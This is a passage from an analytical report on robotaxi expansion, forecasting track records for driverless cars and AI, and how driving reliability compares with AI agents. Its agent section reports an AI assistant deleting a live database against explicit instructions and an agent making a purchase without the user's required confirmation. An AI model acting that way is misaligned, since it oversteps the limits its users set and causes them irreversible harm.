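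The number of assistants has to grow with the fleet unless the software improves. At the same ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 465 assistants on duty at any time. Filling each seat through the week takes around five employees, so that would mean employing more than 2,300 people. Hiring them would be a serious task, but hardly enough to stop the expansion.

### What a ride costs

Waymo does not publish its cost per vehicle or per ride, and neither can be calculated from Alphabet's accounts, which report Waymo's results as part of a division called Other Bets. According to Hong, the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, so it spent about $2.42 billion in those three months.

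Dividing that by Waymo's rides gives about $310 per ride, but this estimate is far too high. The division also sells internet services, and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) lists drone deliveries and drug discovery among its other businesses. Much of Waymo's own spending goes to software and to cities where service has not opened yet.

The division's revenue is also hard to use. It rose by only 8% in a year, while Waymo's rides in California rose by 53%. Either average fares fell steeply or another business in the division shrank, and the accounts do not show which. The division's entire revenue equals about $48 per Waymo ride, so the average fare must be below that.

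Suppose a car costs $100,000 with all its equipment, lasts five years and gives 20 rides a day. The vehicle then costs $2.74 a ride. At ten rides a day, it costs $5.48. Doubling the number of rides therefore lowers the vehicle cost per ride as much as halving the car's price, which is another reason empty miles matter.

Investors and lenders are covering the losses for now. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced $16 billion of new investment in February, at a valuation of $126 billion. In October the company borrowed $5 billion, its first large loan. If Waymo spent the whole loan on the 16,000 extra cars it wants, it could pay $312,500 for each one, so money to buy cars is evidently not scarce at the moment. But lenders expect repayment, so the company will eventually have to earn more from a ride than the ride costs.

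### Baidu and the Chinese cities

China followed a similar path, with cheaper cars and more local control. According to the World Economic Forum, Beijing became the first Chinese city with a large robotaxi fleet in 2021, and Wuhan and Chongqing had joined it by 2024. The United States also had three such cities that year: Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

Baidu, the search company that runs the Apollo Go service, reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. Its weekly rides passed 250,000 by the end of October, about six months after Waymo reached the same number. Baidu said in 2024 that its newest taxi cost about 200,000 yuan, or less than $30,000.

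A cheap car does not guarantee a profitable service. Taxi fares and drivers' wages are much lower in China than in America, so removing the driver saves less money on each trip. Baidu may need its cheaper car just to compete with human drivers, while Waymo can charge higher American fares.

The rules differ too. Chinese cities usually authorise a limited number of cars in a particular district and then relax the limits. In August 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing became the first to let Baidu charge for rides with nobody at the wheel, but each allowed only five cars, and only in the daytime. By early 2025 Wuhan had hundreds of robotaxis, according to the World Economic Forum.

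This approach lets officials see how a small fleet behaves before they permit a larger one, and a city that wants the industry can move quickly. But a permit in one city is weak evidence that the next will grant one. American companies mostly deal with state governments, so a single approval or suspension can affect several cities.

### One ride in a hundred, one mile in ten thousand

Waymo's rides are still a small part of American ride-hailing. Lyft reported 828 million rides in 2024, almost all of them in the United States, and had about a quarter of the market. That implies roughly 3.3 billion ride-hailing trips a year, or 64 million a week. Waymo's share is then

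600,000 / 64,000,000 ≈ 0.9%.

The market has probably grown since 2024, which would make the share slightly smaller. Including the other driverless companies would make the share slightly larger, but none is close to Waymo's size.

The share of all driving is far smaller. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives a rate of 50 million miles a quarter, or 3.8 million a week. By late November the rate had risen to about 6 million a week, according to FutureSearch, which is 312 million a year. The RAND study of test mileage put American driving at nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so

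312,000,000 / 3,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.01%.

That is about one mile in 10,000, and only about half of those miles have a passenger on board if California is typical.

A service that starts from such a low share can double every year and still go almost unnoticed. Growing from 0.01% to 1% of all driving takes between six and seven doublings, which would take about six years if each doubling took 11 months, or eleven years if each took 20.

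The size of the taxi market also limits how far robotaxis can spread. If they took over all 3.3 billion ride-hailing trips, at 8.2 miles of driving each, they would cover about 27 billion miles, or 0.9% of the national total. To grow much beyond that, they would have to replace trips that people now make in their own cars. Car owners compare the fare with the cost of fuel and parking, so robotaxis would need to become much cheaper than today's taxis.

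### Money and permits, or technology?

People in the industry sometimes argue that driving is a solved problem and that only money and permits still hold driverless cars back. Waymo made a similar claim in February, when it said it was "no longer proving a concept". The best evidence for this view comes from San Diego. Waymo said in a filing that the California DMV approved its expansion there on 21 November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also had to approve it, did not do so until mid-August 2026.

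Waymo waited almost nine months for that decision. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California* (2026) reports that Waymo could not charge Californians for rides in its new vehicle, the Ojai, during the wait, so it offered them for free. The company began taking riders in San Diego less than three weeks after the approval. The cars were evidently ready, and the missing permit was the main cause of the delay.

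Texas suggests that permission was not the only limit. The state has allowed cars without a human driver since 2017, yet Herger's figures show only about 500 Waymo taxis across Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in September. The Commission approved Sacramento on the same day as San Diego, but Sacramento was not among the areas that opened in September. Besides permission, a service needs a depot, several hundred cars and enough riders to fill them.

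Mapping does not seem to be the main obstacle in cities that Waymo already serves. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took place within a week in October. The service areas on Herger's list totaled about 1,600 square miles in September, so coverage grew by roughly a sixth. The fleet took several months to grow by the same proportion.

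Freeway driving is not yet solved. In November the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways after three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, including in states that had not ordered it to. This was the second such halt in 2026.

The November ban is formally a permit restriction, but its cause is technical, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports two recalls that followed on 20 November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Storms also interrupted service in the Bay Area for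 about two days that month.

Without freeways, long trips take much longer and the airport is harder to reach. Weekly rides in California were 9% lower in July and August, when Waymo was mostly off the freeways, than in June, and they recovered in September as access returned. That drop could overstate the effect of losing freeways, since summer travel may explain part of it, or understate it, since the cars had already left the freeways by June.

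We can separate the causes by imagining each one removed. If Waymo had unlimited money and every permit, it could put thousands more cars on city streets, but it would still have to fix how they behave around roadworks and police before using freeways without restrictions. Perfect software without new money would leave it with 4,488 cars, each of which would have to give about 32 rides a day to reach a million rides a week.

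Driverless service for short trips in mild weather is now limited mostly by the supply of cars, the cost of running them and the number of people who want to ride, while the limits on a service that could replace a private car are still partly technical. The plan for 20,000 cars will help to show how much each limit matters. If Waymo builds the cars and they stay as busy as today's, money was the main constraint. If the share of empty miles keeps rising as the cars arrive, Waymo will have to look for the problem in its prices, its service areas or the trips its cars can't yet make.

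## Which forecasters did better, and why?

Most of the missed dates came from people building the vehicles or funding them. Outsiders also made forecasts with dates, including a roboticist who scores his own predictions every year, thousands of amateurs in forecasting tournaments, and a panel of AI experts. Several of them were more accurate than the companies, but their scores depend heavily on how the questions were worded.

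### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. Many companies were then promising driverless cars within two or three years. Brooks (2018) gave most events a "no earlier than" date.

He based his dates on how much of each technology people already used on a large scale. Factories had made most of the parts for electric cars for decades, so he thought these cars could spread fairly soon. Driverless cars were still prototypes. A German van had driven itself for 20 km on a public motorway in 1987, but he thought researchers had spent the next thirty years mostly on the driving and had done little work on picking up and dropping off passengers.

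Brooks also expected people to adopt new technology slowly even when there were no technical obstacles. His example was the internet's addressing system. Engineers defined a replacement with more addresses in 1996, yet in 2014 the old system still carried 99% of traffic. He admitted that his method would have predicted a complete switch by about 2010.

| Event | Brooks's date | Situation in December 2026 | Verdict |
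|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops and limited hours in a major US city | Not before 2021 (2022 in one copy of the list) | Waymo opened in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 | Slightly too pessimistic, if suburbs count |
| Driverless taxis over wider areas of 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo passed 10 metropolitan areas in spring 2026 | Right |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo serves about 15 metropolitan areas | Probably right |
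| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within their area | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered nearly this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Too pessimistic by about 8 years, unless remote help disqualifies it |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable district | 2027 to 2031 | No city is close | Probably too optimistic |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right, but still far too optimistic |

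The industry's record is much worse. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due, and by Brooks's count none of the promised events had happened.

His score depends on what "driverless" means. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he did not expect before 2032, but he does not count it because people in an operations centre advise the cars. That is a serious objection, since much of the point of a driverless taxi was to stop paying people to help it drive.

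The argument against it is stronger. Brooks's 2018 prediction did not mention remote help, and SAE's standard allows such help at Level 4 as long as the car can reach a safe stop by itself. He also wrote that the cars were believed to need help every few miles, but California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show one assisted stop about every 200 miles. Those figures may leave out advice given to moving cars.

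In mid-2026, Brooks relaxed the definition for another of his predictions, the 50-city forecast. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he accepts services with remote help when he judges that forecast. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 forecast, he would have to mark it wrong.

He declared the 50-city forecast correct eighteen months early, reasoning that Waymo would double to ten major cities in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo has already passed ten. It would still have to expand very quickly to prove him wrong, but perhaps not as quickly as the count of 15 areas suggests, because a single area such as Phoenix contains several of the hundred biggest cities.

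"No earlier than" forecasts are also easier to get right than forecasts of a specific date. They stay correct if the event never happens, so someone who answered "not before 2050" to every question would score very well until one of the events occurred. A better test is how soon the event followed the forecast date. Waymo reached ten areas little more than a year after Brooks's earliest date, which is impressive for a forecast made eight years before. He was wrong about electric cars, though less wrong than the enthusiasts.

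### Amateur crowds

Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events, posed the question *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* The community forecast from 198 people was 35%, and the answer turned out to be no.

Forecasters often grade such answers with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(p − x)²,

where p is the probability they gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The crowd scored 0.35², or about 0.12. A person who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, and an executive who was 95% sure would have scored 0.90. One question can't show whether 35% was the right number, because an event with a 35% chance fails to happen about two times in three anyway.

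Tournaments provide more questions. The Wharton School and Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, ran two on the car industry. The first lasted from April to December 2016 and drew 1,530 people. The second lasted from July 2017 to August 2018 and drew nearly 1,600. Eight of its 17 questions were about autonomous vehicles.

Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* that the crowd ended up on the right side of 15 of the 17 questions. That total overstates the crowd's foresight, because it was right from the start on only five and switched to the right side of the other ten as the deadline approached, when news had often made the answer fairly clear.

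On six of the eight questions about autonomous vehicles, the crowd started out too optimistic or leaned that way. General Motors' self-driving unit had announced that it would test cars in New York City, and forecasters at first gave about a 70% chance that it would do so before April 2018. They cut this to about 35% in the first half of January and then gradually to zero, and the company did not run the tests. The crowd was also up to 90% confident that California would receive fewer than ten crash reports about autonomous vehicles in the first half of 2018, but the state received 26.

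These amateurs had no cars to sell, so their early optimism can't have come from a wish to attract customers. They may have picked it up from company announcements. More importantly, unlike the companies, they changed their minds within weeks when the expected preparations did not appear.

The crowd's one clear failure on autonomous vehicles was a question about whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018. Forecasters started at about 75% and dropped to 15%. The organisers resolved the question as "yes" in March, because their rules counted a programme for invited riders and allowed an employee on board outside the driver's seat. This gave the crowd a Brier score of 0.72. Under an ordinary reading of "driverless" and "open to the public", the launch didn't happen until October 2020, so the question would have resolved as "no" and the same 15% forecast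 would have scored an excellent 0.02.

The organisers also inferred from the answers that the industry's progress had slowed modestly, because three of four questions had gone well for autonomous vehicles in 2016 but only three of eight in 2017–18. But two of the three that went well in 2017–18 were about a legal settlement between Waymo and Uber and the number of developers who had copied Baidu's software, not about how well cars drive.

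Some evidence suggests that individual skill lasts. Three people finished in the top ten of both tournaments. If all 1,583 entrants to the second had been equally likely to do well, the expected number would have been less than 0.1. Some of this overlap may reflect stamina, since the top ten also answered more questions than most.

It is harder to establish what the better forecasters did differently. In *Peering into a crystal ball*, Kapoor and Wilde (2023) argue that the best forecasters of an industry keep looking for relevant news and adjust their beliefs in proportion to it, whatever their experience or expertise. Kapoor and Wilde also found that this habit helps less when uncertainty is very high. That limit matters for driverless cars because in 2018 even someone who followed the news closely could not easily tell Waymo's prospects from Cruise's.

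### Why one study found 76% and another 14%

Military forecasts show how much the scoring rule matters. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (untrue) to 1 (entirely true).

The forecasts averaged 0.76 overall, but those about information technologies, such as sensors, networks and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical ones, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. An older study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, with about 80% correct for computers and communications and less than half correct in other fields. One plausible reason is that computing had been getting steadily cheaper for years, so forecasters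 could extend a trend.

One of the 81 forecasts was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Seven of nine assessors gave it the full score of 1, and the other two gave it 0.7 and 0.3, for an average of 0.89. Yet the US Army had no such vehicle in regular service, and its programme to build robotic scouts began only in 2019.

The assessors followed rules that counted a forecast as entirely true if any technologically advanced country had a finished and tested system (TRL 8), if a company offered one for sale, or if anyone used one, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this test because armies often wait for a war before they buy in quantity, and they wanted to judge the technology separately from politics. The test is reasonable for someone who plans research, but readers can learn little from a score of 0.76 about what soldiers received.

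The list also contained some easy forecasts, such as that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield and that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s. But Kott and Perconti made some forecasts harder by removing the forecasters' caveats. They did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted.

Fye and colleagues reached a much less favorable result in 2013. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, they found that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 or more years ahead did. To count as a success, a forecast could miss the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the event happened between 2014 and 2026, so a forecast also failed if the event happened too early.

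By this rule, only one of the fifteen company promises earlier in the report succeeds, or about 7%. That promise was Honda's, made three and a half years ahead, which allows an error of about a year, and it was met less than three months late. A forecaster can therefore describe the same history as mostly successful or mostly failed, depending on whether the test is that a working example existed or that it arrived on time. People deciding when to buy vehicles or retrain drivers need the second test.

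### Experts and a superforecaster on robotaxis

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks a panel of 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments, for forecasts about AI for specific dates. One question was what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in Level 4 vehicles in 2027 and 2030. The institute gave a starting figure of 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024.

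*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an expert median of 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030. The general public expected 12% for 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, expected only 2.2% in 2027. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Waymo's figures and an analysis by Goldman Sachs suggested to him that the share was doubling every year, so he simply extended that trend:

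0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% for 2027, and 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% for 2030.

To get from 0.27% to 7.3% in three years, the share would need to triple every year. The experts' 2030 figure implies growth of only about 40% a year after that. Individual experts may not have predicted this odd path, since each median can come from a different person.

| Last quarter of | Mayland's doubling | Path through the expert medians | Estimated share |
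|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2026 | 1.1% | 2.4% | About 0.9% |
| 2027 | 2.2% | 7.3% | — |
| 2030 | 17.3% | 20% | — |

Mayland is well ahead so far. Waymo's share of about 0.9% in November 2026 would have to grow roughly eightfold by the end of 2027 to reach the expert median. Even if Waymo had the 20,000 cars it wants by then, and each gave 20 rides a day, it would provide 2.8 million rides a week, or about 4.4% of the market. Other companies would have to supply the remaining rides needed to reach the median. If the institute uses an average for the whole of 2027, the median will be even harder to reach.

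His own forecast could also be wrong, because the share would have to more than double in about a year and Waymo's ride growth has slowed sharply since spring.

Mayland thought the experts had given too little weight to factories, capital and permits. He compared AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but can only discharge slowly, because companies have to deal with regulators city by city. He also did a pre-mortem, imagining how his forecast might turn out to be wrong. It would be too low if regulators stood aside and Musk turned many existing Teslas into taxis at once, and too high if a serious accident led to a year without growth.

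This does not show that superforecasters as a group know more about cars than experts do. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate in an earlier tournament on global risks with 169 participants, based on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Mayland's advantage came from checking a growth rate, which any expert could have done.

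### The same panel on mathematics

The panel looks too hopeful about taxis in 2027, but it was too cautious about mathematics. The institute asked the panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one when the panel answered.

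The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Mayland gave 2% by the end of 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

Quanta Magazine reported in September 2026 that AI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean proof checker had verified the proof. The report came more than a year before the earliest deadline.

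The 2027 question may still resolve as "no". It will do so automatically unless there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If people did part of the work, a "yes" also requires most of a panel of five specialists to agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

Mayland gave 2027 a probability close to zero because he had read the Clay Institute's rules. The Institute waits at least two years after a proof appears in a suitable publication before awarding the prize, and it also requires general acceptance among mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof at once, the wait would last until September 2028. If the question resolves as "no", his Brier score will be nearly perfect, even though what most readers care about had happened.

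The rules could even affect 2030. The Clay Institute took seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, after it was proved. A similar delay would last until 2033, though computer-checked proofs may win acceptance faster. The forecasting institute could also accept an informal statement from the Clay Institute that a proof is correct, since its question does not strictly require an award.

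A smaller group of forecasters was slightly more optimistic than the panel, even though its question had stricter criteria. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, and the question required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. If the panel's probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2040, it reaches 50% in about 2038.

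Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and had an obvious interest in being optimistic, gave the most accurate timing. At the beginning of 2025 he said his company might be a year and a half from solving one of these problems, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed about 20 months later. Mayland had given his statement a lot of weight, and suspected that other forecasters had not seen it or had not believed it.

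A proof is finished once someone has found and checked it, while serving a tenth of the ride-hailing market takes tens of thousands of cars that must be insured, parked and cleaned. This difference probably explains why the same experts could underestimate the speed of progress in mathematics and overestimate it in ride-hailing. Correcting all their forecasts for the same amount of optimism would have made the mathematics forecast worse.

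### Honest optimism or salesmanship?

People tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, even if they know that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy. Planners picture their planned steps and forget to ask how long such work usually takes.

Sensible estimates for each step of a project can add up to a bad estimate for the whole. Suppose a project has five steps in a row, each with a two-thirds chance of taking one year and a one-third chance of taking three. One year is the most likely time for each step, so the planner promises the whole project in five years. The chance of finishing that quickly is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, and the average completion time is 8.3 years.

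Incentives also push forecasters toward early dates. A founder who gives an early date can attract investors, engineers and customers who pay in advance. A military programme office competes with other programmes for money, and may lose if it gives a cautious schedule. The people who approved the early date have often changed jobs by the time it passes.

Forecasters who honestly underestimate the work should improve after seeing the record of similar projects, but those who give early dates to sell something will give the same dates again. The best way to tell them apart would be to compare their public forecasts with what they wrote privately at the time. If the private dates were just as early, the error was probably honest.

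Apple comes closest to such a test, because it had no public date to promote and its reported internal targets still kept slipping. Its managers may still have wanted to please their superiors. Companies' spending also suggests that they believed their forecasts, since Ford and Volkswagen probably would not have put $3.6 billion into Argo AI if they had thought its product was decades away.

The consultancy McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports that industry experts answering its surveys have also pushed back most of their dates, by one to two years since the 2023 survey. They now expect large-scale robotaxi use around the world in 2030 instead of 2029, and viable driverless trucks in 2032 instead of 2031. People answering a survey have less to gain from an early date than a chief executive speaking publicly, but these experts still later judged their own dates too early.

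Incentives better explain other evidence. Managers of the Army's radio programmes kept their engineers away from colleagues on Future Combat Systems to stop news of technical trouble from spreading. Tesla did not disclose in its 2016 film that the route had been mapped or that some attempts had failed. Its lawyers later defended Musk's forecasts as puffery, though they may have chosen that argument only because it could win the case.

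Repeated misses are harder to interpret. Musk's estimate stayed at about a year for five years. We would expect that from a salesman, but also from an engineer who keeps finding a new problem after solving the last one. Aurora's shrinking delays suggest that it was learning, but an outsider can't infer either company's motives from such a record.

Doubters can have interests too. Brooks's own company sells mobile robots for warehouses, and he compares them favourably with taxis that need remote help. His reputation also rests partly on being the realist among enthusiasts, which gives him a reason not to admit that something arrived early.

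### Sceptics whom growth overtook

By late 2023, after many missed promises, doubt had become the safer opinion. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated" after authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets. It also quoted Brooks, who warned that another AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest, might begin soon.

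No such winter came, and the conclusion about taxis was wrong within a year. The sceptics had judged every company by the failure of one, Cruise, which California had suspended. Waymo kept operating and expanded its fleet almost sevenfold between June 2024 and November 2026.

Brooks made a similar mistake about Tesla. In his January 2026 scorecard he wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would matter in the United States, and that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. He thought its taxi without a steering wheel was years away from realistic deployment and might never arrive. That car was carrying passengers by September, and by late November Tesla's driverless service had spread well beyond Austin.

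Tesla's missed targets had given him good reason to doubt. But a long record of missed deadlines is much stronger evidence that the next date is unreliable than that the product will never exist.

Some cautious forecasts have been more accurate because they described what kind of service would arrive as well as how soon. In *Fuel for thought waiting for autonomy* (2023), S&P Global Mobility expected that for at least a decade autonomy would mean taxis confined to set areas and private cars that still need some attention from a driver. Three years later, that still describes almost all automated driving on the road, although the taxis have spread faster than the mood in 2023 suggested.

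Sceptics could have avoided the worst errors by looking at growth as well as size. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided about one in 370 American ride-hailing trips, a share that was easy to dismiss after a decade of promises. But Waymo more than tripled its yearly rides in 2025. Even at Mayland's slower rate of doubling, the share would exceed one in six by 2030. A forecaster who expects much less needs a reason to think growth will stop.

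## How far does the driving record apply to AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. It might fix a bug by reading files, editing code and running tests, or settle a complaint by looking up an order and issuing a refund. People who build and study agents often compare them with driverless cars. Some argue that agents will take just as long to become dependable, while others argue that the comparison is misleading.

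### The argument that agents will repeat the delay

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, expected a decade of agents instead of a year of them. When Patel asked him why in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he replied that an agent should be something like an employee or an intern. By that standard, he said, the agents of October 2025 "just don't work", partly because they could not operate a computer well or remember what people told them.

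The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents a day before he heard Andrej Karpathy's interview. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) noted that Karpathy defined agents differently. They could therefore both be right, just as "self-driving cars by 2020" was true of a demonstration but not of a car people could buy.

Karpathy based his figure of ten years mostly on intuition from about 15 years of seeing how predictions about AI turned out, but he also made a more specific argument from driving. In about 2014 he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars and thought the product was very close, but the public service opened six years later. He argued that the gap between demonstration and product is large wherever failures do too much harm, because engineers have to add one nine of reliability after another (90%, 99%, 99.9%).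 He said this applies to serious software too, since a single mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In both cases, better software gathered better experience, which in turn improved the software. AlphaZero needed only hours because losing a game does no harm, while the cars took over two decades, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to safety limits on how much developers could expand each round of driving.

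Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to face a milder version of this limit. Booking travel is far less dangerous than driving, but few customers would let an agent learn by booking them the wrong flights. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so an agent may have to learn it on the job, separately at each firm. Privacy rules can prevent what is learned at one firm from being used at another.

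Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a failure that appeared only in real use. Waymo's cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another constantly. Each car may have worked well alone, and a test of one car would have missed the problem. Companies that put many agents to work together should expect similar surprises.

### The argument that agents are different

Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debated this question in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that training on games, code and simulations might transfer to work where examples are scarce. She suggested that with enough of that practice, an agent might need 10,000 real examples to learn a lawyer's job instead of 10 million.

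She also doubted that developers would have to work laboriously for each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%. In her view, agents were unreliable largely because they were bad at noticing their own mistakes and at learning from a few examples. If both skills reached human level, reliability might improve without massive data collection. Narayanan replied that a long delay was likely but not logically necessary. He also agreed that a real-world skill developed mostly in a laboratory would be strong evidence against his position.

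The driving record only partly supports Cotra's view. Waymo did well in Atlanta after relatively few miles there, which suggests that driving skill transfers between cities. But Waymo had already spent years on public roads elsewhere, so its success in Atlanta is not the laboratory result that would have changed Narayanan's mind.

Narayanan pointed out that the consequences of errors vary widely. He found AI research tools more useful than shopping agents because they only write something for a person to read, while a shopping agent spends money. This suggests that agents will spread quickly in some jobs and slowly in others.

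In his interview, Patel pointed out that driving teams spent years teaching software to recognise objects and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations, whereas today's large models already have much of that ability. Taking a model into a new line of work might therefore be like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy was not sure how much of that ability the models already had, because they still had many gaps.

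The other difference is that Waymo needs more cars to give many more rides, while a software company can start another copy of an agent on chips in a data centre. Karpathy agreed and said that purely digital work is "a million times easier" to change than anything physical. Chips are also scarce and expensive, but the same chip can serve a programmer in the morning and an accountant in the afternoon.

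Sharing one model also means that a defect in an update can reach every user at once, as Waymo's school-bus defect reached its whole fleet.

Agents can also do so much work that rare errors become common. Patel suggested that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without a serious mistake, roughly the interval he gave for human drivers. A programmer works about 14,000 hours in seven years. A thousand copies of an agent, working without stopping at a human's pace, would do that much work in 14 hours. If each copy made one serious mistake every 14,000 hours, the group would average more than one a day.

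### Driving beside four kinds of agent work

The risk from AI agents varies by job, so each job needs its own comparison with driving. The entries below are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Work | Cost of a bad error | Can people undo it? | How easily can they check it? | Who has to approve it? | Hardware for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Injury or death | No | Over millions of miles | State or city regulators | A car |
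| Coding | Usually low, but very high in live systems | Usually, from a saved copy | Fairly easily, by tests and review | Usually only the employer | None |
| Customer service | Usually low to moderate | Often, with a refund or correction | From records of each conversation | Usually only the company | None |
| Medical decisions | Injury or death | Often not | Slowly, as patients recover or don't | Often regulators and hospitals | Little |
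| Payments | Anything from trivial to ruinous | Sometimes, if someone notices in time | Easily for the amount, less so for what the payer wanted | Account holders and often banks | None |

Coding is the agent task least like driving, because a programmer can let an agent try a change on a copy of the software, run the tests and discard a bad attempt. The programmer loses that protection once the agent can change a live system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites an assistant from the company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions forbidding it.

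Passing tests is also weaker evidence of competence for an agent than for a person. Gavran argues in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* that people trust a human programmer's tested code partly because they know what mistakes humans tend to make. An agent can make stranger mistakes that nobody thought to test for. For the same reason, a short road test can qualify a teenager but not a robotaxi.

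Medical decisions have more in common with driving. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. The tool was a statistical model, not an agent, but an agent could fail in the same way, and regulators have good reason to demand evidence from real hospitals.

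Payments need no hardware and little skill, but a wrong payment can be hard to recover. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without its user's required confirmation. A bank can reduce the danger by capping how much an agent may spend, much as Waymo limits where its cars may go. Spending caps would let companies introduce payment agents sooner but would make the agents less useful.

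### One hundred steps in a row

Agents can fail at long tasks even if they rarely make mistakes. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of finishing correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Now suppose a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and the agent corrects every error it catches. The chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, so the chance of success becomes

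0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

Software agents can often check their work and correct a mistake before it does harm. Cars rarely can, because a check that detects a collision comes too late. This difference is the best reason to expect agents to improve faster than cars did.

Both calculations assume that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another. Real errors tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands the request at the start may get all 100 steps wrong, then get every step right on the next task. At the same average error rate, an agent whose errors cluster completes more tasks without a mistake than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where all its errors fall in 1% of tasks, it completes the other 99% without a mistake.

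But clustering makes checks less useful if the checker shares the agent's misunderstanding. Suppose 0.2 percentage points of the 1% error rate per step come from mistakes the checker can never detect. Even if it catches nine in ten of the rest, the remaining error rate is 0.28%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps falls to about 76%.

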